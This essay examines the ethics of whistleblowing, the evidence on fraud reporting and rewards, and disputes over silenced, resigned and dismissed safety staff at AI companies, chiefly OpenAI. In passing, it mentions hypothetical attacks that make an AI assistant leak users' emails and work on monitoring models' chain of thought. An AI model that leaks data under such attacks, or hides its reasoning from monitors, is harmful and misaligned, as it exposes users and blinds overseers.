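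Neither theory deals much with how much an employee has to lose. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing is always more than duty requires, given that employers demote, bully and dismiss whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison. Kenyon argues that the duty should grow with a person's privilege and security. He also criticises the usual insistence on reporting internally first, because employers may silence and punish a worker with little standing before anyone outside hears of the problem. On this view, a senior AI researcher with valuable shares and several job offers has a stronger duty to speak up than a contractor whose visa depends on the job.

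### What the employer can say

Employers can fairly point out that staff see trade secrets, customers' data and half-finished work because they promised not to pass them on. But that promise has limits, and can't oblige anyone to help hide a serious danger from the people it threatens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, some philosophers answer instead that employees owe no loyalty, since a job is only an exchange of labour for money. That answer is weaker, because people should generally keep their promises even to those they owe no loyalty.

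Whistleblowers can also be wrong. Suppose the tester's 40 attacks worked only because of a setting that no customer uses. A newspaper story about an assistant that leaks people's emails would still reduce the company's sales, and the company might have to reveal how its defences work to rebut it. This is a good reason to take weak evidence to a regulator, who can check it in private and drop the matter, before taking it to a journalist.

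The employer's best argument against whistleblowing may be that leaks discourage candour. People speak frankly in meetings partly because they trust that their remarks will stay private. If somebody leaks the minutes of a launch meeting, the next meeting may have no minutes, just as some staff at General Motors took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the lawyers didn't want any. Safety would suffer because people with worries would stop raising them. But leaking a test result does much less of this damage than leaking what a colleague said about it, so a whistleblower who cares about candour can usually disclose the evidence without the conversation.

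The philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola see whistleblowing as part of how a sound organisation corrects itself, and argue that it need not set employees against the organisation. In their view, an internal investigator who reports corruption is only doing their job. Jing (2024), who summarises their view in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that this works only where the organisation is already open and accountable. Employees at such organisations seldom need to report wrongdoing externally.

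### Four ways of speaking out

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five elements that definitions of whistleblowing usually include: an insider, information that isn't public, illegal or immoral activity, disclosure outside the chain of command, and an intention to solve the problem. All four cases below involve that intention, so the table covers only the other elements.

| | Tyler Shultz, Theranos | Christopher Wylie, Cambridge Analytica | 2024 open letter on AI risks | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic |
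|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider? | Employee | Former employee | Current and former employees | Employee until he resigned |
| New information? | The company was deceiving people about whether its products worked | The firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles | No specific finding | Executives' private fears |
| Wrong or danger? | Illegal deception | Misuse of personal data | Risks of AI in general | A race to build superintelligence |
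| Told whom? | A state regulator | *The Guardian* | The public | The public, on X |

Shultz's whistleblowing is easy to justify because he had evidence of a crime and took it to an official with the power to act. It still cost his family hundreds of thousands of dollars because Theranos's lawyers pursued them.

Wylie's leak to a newspaper in 2018 shows a weakness in Davis's theory. Wylie claimed to have come up with the idea of harvesting the profiles, which would make him one of the people most complicit in it. Yet Davis counts only current insiders as whistleblowers, and Wylie had already left. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this requirement would also exclude Edward Snowden, which many people find absurd. A journalist can't order a company to stop, but can reach people with the power to do so. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019),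 Wylie risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements, and his disclosures set off a series of federal inquiries.

In the open letter, AI company employees asked for better conditions for whistleblowing, including a right to warn the public. The letter was not itself whistleblowing, because it disclosed no particular finding. An open letter could be whistleblowing if, for example, five testers signed one saying that new attacks on the assistant succeed 15% of the time, and the company was hiding this.

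### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He announced his resignation in a thread on X on 8 September 2026. The thread had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026).

Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but "I hear the same people express fear privately", according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to get there first because nobody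 else would act responsibly.

Forlini's complaint that Coxon did not say what anyone should do is a little unfair. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, Coxon suggested that American companies agree on a pace of development, and that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions. These suggestions are not a detailed plan, but a warning can be useful without one.

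Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). But he stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that the worry is about future ones (International Business Times Australia, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*). Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, said that concern tends to rise with seniority. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks".

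These replies were arguably more informative than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found them more shocking because former employees had made such claims before. Someone who leaves may be disillusioned or unusually anxious, but Hubinger and Marks still worked at the company and had nothing obvious to gain by agreeing.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the thread was "highly concerning", and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, used it to promote his bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff. But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that congressional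 leaders showed little urgency three days after the post. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and its Speaker was planning a vote on data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

The resignation's other effects are unclear. California enacted a law on independent AI auditors the day after the post, but legislators had passed the bill before Coxon resigned. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI that same day about the Hugging Face break-in, but several other lawmakers had already sent similar letters.

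Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Coxon a whistleblower in the headline, but the word fits badly. He was an insider who went outside the chain of command to try to solve a problem, but he had no specific finding. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and feared only that pressure would make it cut corners later. He also said that serious leaders in the industry were already on record as expecting possible human extinction, so the private fears were at most partly secret. By contrast, Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in June, objected that a Pentagon contract lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons, a claim that anyone who can read the contract can check.

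De George's condition about internal channels hardly applies to Coxon either. It is meant to give superiors the chance to act on something they don't know, but Anthropic's leaders knew these risks and had chosen their strategy anyway. Coxon dissented from that strategy and then left. Complicity explains his choice better than harm prevention does, because his own work helped make the models more powerful, and he acknowledged that resigning would not by itself slow the race.

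Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to say this, leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. People rarely give up money for a publicity stunt, so this is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that he was right. A regulator would learn more from the tester's weekend of attacks than from a post with 150 million views.

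### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

The best-known evidence on what whistleblowers achieve comes from corporate fraud. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against large American companies, then removed suits that courts had dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million or that otherwise looked weak. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first revealed it.

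Employees exposed 17% of the fraud cases, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Journalists exposed 13%, as did industry regulators. Dyck and colleagues think employees did well because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. The person the press calls the whistleblower is not always the one who exposed the fraud. Sherron Watkins became famous for Enron, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, which started the process of exposing the fraud earlier.

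Employees did not give their names in 45% of the cases they exposed. Of those who were named, 82% said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't speak up again. The 82% describes about 20 people at most, since employees exposed only 37 of the 216 cases (17%) and almost half of those were anonymous. It also relies on the employees' own accounts and counts changes of duties as well as dismissals, so it is a weak estimate of the risk that a whistleblower runs, though it is often quoted as one.

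A bigger problem with the figure is that Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that became public, and the employees who appear in the news are not typical of those who report wrongdoing. Suppose that 100 employees report serious wrongdoing to their companies. In 70 cases the company fixes the problem and leaves the employee alone. In the other 30 it leaves the problem unfixed and punishes the employee, and 20 of those employees go to the press. The true rate of retaliation is 30%, but a researcher who works from newspapers will find 20 whistleblowers, all of them punished.

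Selection can also hide the risk of retaliation. Suppose that another 50 employees knew of wrongdoing but kept quiet because they correctly expected their employers to dismiss them for reporting it. If they had reported it, the dismissal rate would have been 80 in 150, or 53%. So even a perfect survey of people who reported would understate the danger facing those who didn't.

Surveys of whole workforces avoid the bias towards famous cases. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. Government workers are harder to dismiss than most, so the figure may be higher in private companies. Kenny (2019), in *Whistleblowing*, draws on the stories of people who reported misconduct in financial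 firms, and argues that speaking up often leads to professional and personal ruin. These stories help to explain how careers are ruined, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Many frauds never come to light. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate how many by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies came under much closer scrutiny after the collapse, which exposed existing frauds. Suppose 2% of ordinary companies are caught committing fraud, against 6% of Andersen's former clients over the same period. If the two groups cheat equally often, ordinary scrutiny catches at most one fraud in three. The share could be lower, because the closer scrutiny must have missed some frauds too.

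Dyck and colleagues did estimate that one in three frauds surfaces, although the 2% and 6% above are invented. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* also estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%. If a third of frauds surface and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds. This figure is rough because it combines two different samples, but in most frauds at least one employee presumably knew.

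### Paying people to report

Under the US False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Healthcare fraud is often fraud against the government, because the government pays so many medical bills. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries, and the difference remained after controlling for other features of the industries. The successful claimants collected $46.7 million on average. By contrast, the researchers found no evidence that the protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

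The comparison doesn't prove that money made the difference, because nurses and billing clerks may see more fraud than workers elsewhere, or care more about it. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, a 2021 study by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, provides better evidence because it uses US appeals court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. Where the incentives became stronger, people filed more suits, the government investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended with the government joining the case or with a settlement.

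The share of successful suits rose, when it should have fallen if rewards mainly attracted people with weak or invented claims, as critics expect. Dyck and colleagues also found, in the 2007 version of their study, that rewards helped to expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. Both results are reassuring, but neither measures how many reports are false, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid bad publicity and an honest employee may lose a sound one for lack of documents.

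Rewards might still weaken internal reporting. *Blowing the Whistle on the Whistleblower Program*, by the law firm Davies, criticised a Canadian scheme, arguing that more enforcement cases don't serve the public better than internal reports that lead companies to correct themselves. It also opposed paying people who took part in the misconduct. Excluding them is morally attractive, but they often have the best evidence, and a scheme that excludes them will receive less information. Paying a share of the money recovered can also tempt employees to wait. At 20%, an employee who reports a $1 million fraud can hope for $200,000, and one who waits until it reaches $10 million can hope for $2 million. The risk that a colleague will report first limits this temptation but doesn't remove it.

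### Dangers that break no law

Some of this should also apply to products that are dangerous but legal. Employees of AI companies learn about risks through their work, just as employees elsewhere learn about fraud, and outsiders know even less about an unreleased model than about a company's accounts. Managers have much the same reasons to punish an employee who delays a launch as one who exposes a false invoice.

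The results on rewards carry over much less well. If a company has broken no law, the government may recover nothing, in which case a 30% share gives no incentive to report. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for each confirmed report, but somebody would have to decide what counts as confirmed. Investigators can check a suspicious invoice against bank records, but they have no similar way to check a researcher's belief that a future model has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Paying for such beliefs would also reward whoever makes the most frightening prediction.

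It is also unknown what share of AI dangers stay hidden. The Arthur Andersen method works because a careful check of old accounts could reveal most of the frauds. But a dangerous product may, by luck, do no harm for years, so nobody can tell whether a warning the company ignored was true or a false alarm.

The fraud research is most useful where a safety risk also involves deception. If the company with the AI assistant tells customers that attacks succeed 0.4% of the time, but the rate in an internal file is 15%, a regulator can compare the two figures without settling any argument about the future of AI. The company may also have broken the law, depending on what it promised its customers.

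## Contracts and dismissals at AI companies

An employee who wants to show a regulator two conflicting figures has almost certainly promised to keep both confidential. Companies need such promises, and most are ordinary. But until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused.

### Shares in exchange for silence

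AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments over several years. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release. It contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise had no end date, and people who signed could not mention that it existed. Those who didn't sign stood to lose all their vested shares.

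A company that wants a departing employee's silence usually has to buy it, for example with extra severance pay. OpenAI instead offered leavers only what they had already earned, so it could afford to ask everyone. It also banned them from mentioning the agreement, which made their silence hard for outsiders to interpret. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. Some explained why, including Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders might have assumed that the quieter ones had no complaints, not knowing how much money they could lose by complaining. In Hirschman's terms, employees were free to exit, but the agreement discouraged them from using their voice to explain why.

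Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the shares he was giving up were about 85% of his family's net worth. According to Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, he told The New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but changed very little. He also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity at 70%. Neither statement contained trade secrets, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement would hardly have covered them, but a promise not to criticise OpenAI could have.

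OpenAI retreated within days of Piper's article. Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he was embarrassed because he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. He may well have signed them without reading them closely, but somebody at OpenAI wrote the clause and others used it. Although OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat of losing them could still have kept people quiet.

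OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to disparage it. A spokesperson said that it had changed its departure process "to remove nondisparagement terms", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Some senators asked the company to commit to not enforcing the old agreements and to remove any other terms it could use to penalise people who raise concerns. In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

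### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes them, and that few people besides employees can hold the companies to account. According to Sherry, they asked AI companies to

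- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid former employees to criticise them;
- create a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board and to regulators;
- support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not retaliate against employees who go public after the official channels have failed them.

Giving up non-disparagement agreements does an honest company little harm, because it can still protect its secrets in other ways. The request about going public is much harder to grant, because it could cover confidential material and somebody has to judge whether the official channels have failed. Thiokol's managers listened to Boisjoly's objections on the night before the Challenger launch and overruled him. An employee in that position will probably think the channels failed, while the company will think they worked and the employee lost the argument,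 so neither can be the only judge.

A company could also grant all four requests and still dismiss a critic for mishandling a document.

### Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister and Kim

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information the company meant.

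Aschenbrenner later gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says he wrote a memo about weak security at OpenAI and shared it with board members after a serious incident, which annoyed the company's leaders. He says OpenAI told him that it dismissed him, instead of only warning him, because of this memo. He says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, the company also objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that advanced AI would probably become a government project. Several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal at OpenAI. OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his dismissal.

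Both sides therefore agree that he shared something, but not on whether it was confidential, and neither the document nor the memo is public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said that staff had raised similar security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. This lends some support to his warning, but it also weakens his account a little, since most of the staff who raised concerns presumably kept their jobs.

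The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in early January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and doubted that the company could keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the allegation of discrimination "absolutely false". The file on the complaint would settle the matter, but OpenAI has a good reason to keep it private, because it also concerns the man who complained.

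Devin Kim, who joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 and rose quickly, filed a lawsuit in California in June 2026. He now heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Kim says that Musk wanted proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected Kim's proposals for safeguards on the chatbot Grok. Kim says he warned repeatedly that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, he alleges that Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

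xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so Kim's is the only detailed account. He filed it days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would hurt most, which shows good timing but doesn't bear on whether he is right. Some of his claims are easy to check. A calendar would show when the presentation was due, and emails should show whether Ba had planned the dismissal before he knew about it.

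### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI called Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed all three. Korbak and Balesni studied how to catch misbehaving models by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

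All of them had spoken out publicly. During the summer, Balesni and others proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. thezvi records that Korbak had posted, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Such statements are a possible motive for OpenAI to dismiss them, but also evidence that the company had tolerated their open criticism for some time.

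The most detailed account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom the staff suspected of passing on the leak. About a week later OpenAI dismissed the three.

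Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source and argue that the article undermined their work. This is plausible, because an article about a technique that makes models stronger and harder to read may encourage rivals to copy it. But someone who wanted outside pressure on OpenAI might also have found the article useful, so the argument about motive is only weak evidence that they weren't the source.

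OpenAI had let METR investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and had made Korbak its technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president for safety research, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

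Being told to talk to someone doesn't give an employee permission to tell them everything, or to use any app. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if somebody steals a phone, but they also destroy the best evidence of what the researchers told Greenblatt. That evidence would have cleared the researchers if they are telling the truth. When Google let its chats disappear, a judge let the jury assume that the missing messages were unfavourable to Google. OpenAI's investigators may have reasoned the same way, although Google had a legal duty to keep its chats and it isn't clear that the researchers did.

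Balesni's dealings with Greenblatt should be easier to check. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it, and that he had discussed the work with a board member and a senior executive. If so, OpenAI should have a record of the permission and a copy of the proposal. He says OpenAI told him on the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property.

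OpenAI told Wang the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. Wang says the executive had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by accident, and she says she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so its objection was presumably to what Wang opened or did with it. The mail system's logs would show whether she opened one message or dozens, and the IT department should still have her requests.

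OpenAI says that the three broke "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues reply that nobody had run an investigation like the one with METR before, that OpenAI was writing its rules as the work went along, and that they followed the rules and habits of the time. They write that if conduct that was normal in September is a reason for dismissal in October, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. Dated copies of the policies would help settle this but probably wouldn't be enough, because many workplaces have strict written rules that managers ignore every day. An employee who follows the managers' example has a fair complaint if the company suddenly enforces the rules.

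**OpenAI hasn't described the breach.** On 9 October OpenAI said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders also promise to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", which implies that they don't consider these good-faith mistakes. The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a "pattern of misconduct" but gave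 no specifics.

The researchers had heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They write that nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it. Either the memo is the undisclosed breach, and OpenAI dismissed them for something it had not asked them about, or the rumour is harming their reputations without justification.

OpenAI's explanations don't contradict one another, but they don't fit together very neatly. Opening an executive's email has little to do with sending a proposal to Greenblatt, yet both led to dismissal at the same hour. A search for a leak may have turned up different offences by different people, or the company may have already decided whom to dismiss and then looked for reasons.

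### Evaluators, Congress and the timing

Less than three weeks before the dismissals, Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Koch and two co-authors complain that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. The timing looks bad but may have an innocent explanation. The Information's article came out before Altman's promise, and OpenAI would probably have looked for the source whatever he had said. Promising access on agreed terms also doesn't mean that each employee can set their own.

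OpenAI had reason to fear spies as well as leaks to the press. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge does not implicate the three researchers, but it makes the security team's nervousness easier to understand.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI thought this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and sought a promise that it would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply had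 been reported by early December.

The lawmakers call the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", a sympathetic label that may not help them. Whistleblowing means going outside the normal chain of command, and the researchers' whole defence is that they didn't. They say that their jobs required them to speak to outsiders and that senior people knew, which would make them dissenters doing authorised work.

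The same letter gives a clearer example of managers overruling a warning. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers write that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

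The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four assessors with whom OpenAI announced agreements in November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers objected to the terms and saw them as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that during his last week he watched evaluators haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

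### A real breach can still be a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that is not the real one, though it may be true. An employee may have broken the rule the company cites but been dismissed for something else. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, because they handle confidential material all day and many of them deal with outsiders.

Suppose that a researcher sends a message, shares a file or talks to an outsider 2,000 times a year, and follows the company's rules 99.9% of the time. The chance of a year without a single breach is

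0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.135

or about 14%. An investigator who could go through the whole year would find something against 86% of researchers, nearly all of whom are careful people.

Suppose that the company has 100 such researchers, of whom ten are outspoken critics. It investigates only the critics, finds real breaches by nine of them, and dismisses those nine. About 78 of the other 90 researchers also broke a rule, but they keep their jobs because the company didn't investigate them. An outsider who learns that the nine broke rules therefore learns almost nothing about why the company dismissed them.

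Honest investigators looking for a leak could end up with a list of critics without having picked anybody for their criticism. If the leak went to an outside safety group, the company will naturally start with the people who talk to such groups, and these will mostly be safety researchers with strong views.

OpenAI has made much the same argument about Apple, which is suing it over trade secrets that former Apple employees allegedly took with them. In its countersuit, OpenAI says that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices for work and so can "accuse virtually any departing employee" of stealing, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple answers that its case is about deliberate theft, not material that people kept by accident. OpenAI presumably sees its own three researchers the way Apple sees its former staff. But anyone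 who accepts that Apple can easily make such an accusation against departing employees should accept that OpenAI can too.

A third possibility, besides a real breach and a pretext, is that OpenAI sincerely believed something untrue. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The company's stated reason would then be its real reason, but the researchers would still have lost their jobs unfairly.

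### What would settle it

An employer with a good reason for dismissing someone may be unable to give it in public. A detailed accusation risks a defamation lawsuit, and it may expose a witness or reveal the secret that the employee leaked. thezvi, which is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that such legal, ethical and practical obstacles exist. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which as a rule protects employees.

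Privacy is a reason to withhold the grounds for a dismissal from the public, but not from the person dismissed. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't because the dismissals were "pretextual". A more likely obstacle than privacy is that he could publish such a letter or use it in court. OpenAI may have learned of this risk from Aschenbrenner's case. He says the company told him exactly why it dismissed him, and his repeating the explanation made OpenAI look worse. Lawyers' advice to say as little as possible may be sound, but an employer that follows it looks the same whether or not it did anything wrong.

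The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish a real reason for dismissing someone from a pretext, and what is public about the October 2026 dismissals.

| Evidence | Suggests the stated reason is real | Suggests a pretext | Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | The company wrote it down before the conduct and enforced it | The company wrote it later, or had always ignored it | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the three say it was still writing some |
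| Start of the investigation | A leak or an automatic alert | A critic's name | A leak; OpenAI questioned other people too |
| Colleagues who did the same | They lost their jobs too | They kept their jobs | Not public |
| Permission | None on file | A manager had approved the conduct | Balesni says OpenAI authorised his contact with Greenblatt |
| Reason given to the employee | Specific, in writing and consistent | Vague, spoken or changing | Spoken only, according to the three; OpenAI later cited a further breach |
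| Chance to answer | Before the decision | None | Security staff questioned them, but they say nobody raised the board memo |
| Who decided | Someone the employee had not criticised | The target of the criticism | Not public |

The most useful evidence is probably how OpenAI treated colleagues who did the same thing. If 40 people at OpenAI used disappearing messages with outsiders and 37 still work there, the company needs a better reason for dismissing the three researchers than their use of Signal. If it dismissed everyone it caught, whatever their opinions, the researchers' case is much weaker. Only OpenAI can make this comparison at present, but it could let an independent person, such as a retired judge, read the files and publish a short conclusion. The three researchers could consent to this, which would remove the objection about their own privacy, though not about anyone else's.

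The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI dismissed the three for their views or for the reasons it gave. There are grounds to doubt that their views were the cause, since the search began with a real leak, other employees faced questions too, and the company had put up with the researchers' criticism for months. But OpenAI's account can't be confirmed either, because nobody outside the company can identify the breach it considers most serious, including the three themselves if they are telling the truth.

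### Why colleagues go quiet either way

Employees who remain at a company have the most to learn from a colleague's dismissal. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but there are good reasons to expect such fear.

Take a colleague who trusts OpenAI and thinks there is an 80% chance that the dismissals were justified. That leaves a 20% chance that the company punishes critics. Suppose that, if it does, raising an unwelcome concern carries a 5% risk of dismissal. The overall risk is

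0.2 × 5% = 1%

Suppose an employee has $5 million in unvested shares and a 1% chance of being dismissed and losing them each time they raise a concern. Raising one costs them $50,000 on average, and although it may prevent a disaster, the benefit goes mostly to other people. So a company can lose many warnings even if most of its staff trust it. Shares that vest over several years give an employer some of the power that OpenAI gave up when it stopped threatening to take back vested shares.

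A colleague who is certain that OpenAI was right to dismiss the three people still doesn't know what they did wrong. It might have been sending a document, using Signal, or talking to METR too often. A cautious person will avoid all of these, including whatever was acceptable. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for photographing a secret design and sending it to a rival, nobody would have had a reason to stop talking to METR.

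Reassurance from management is unlikely to fix this. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they never dismiss people for raising concerns and that they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. They may be sincere, but a company that punished critics would issue the same statement. Almost all of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition to slow AI development presumably still have their jobs, which is better evidence for the company's claim.

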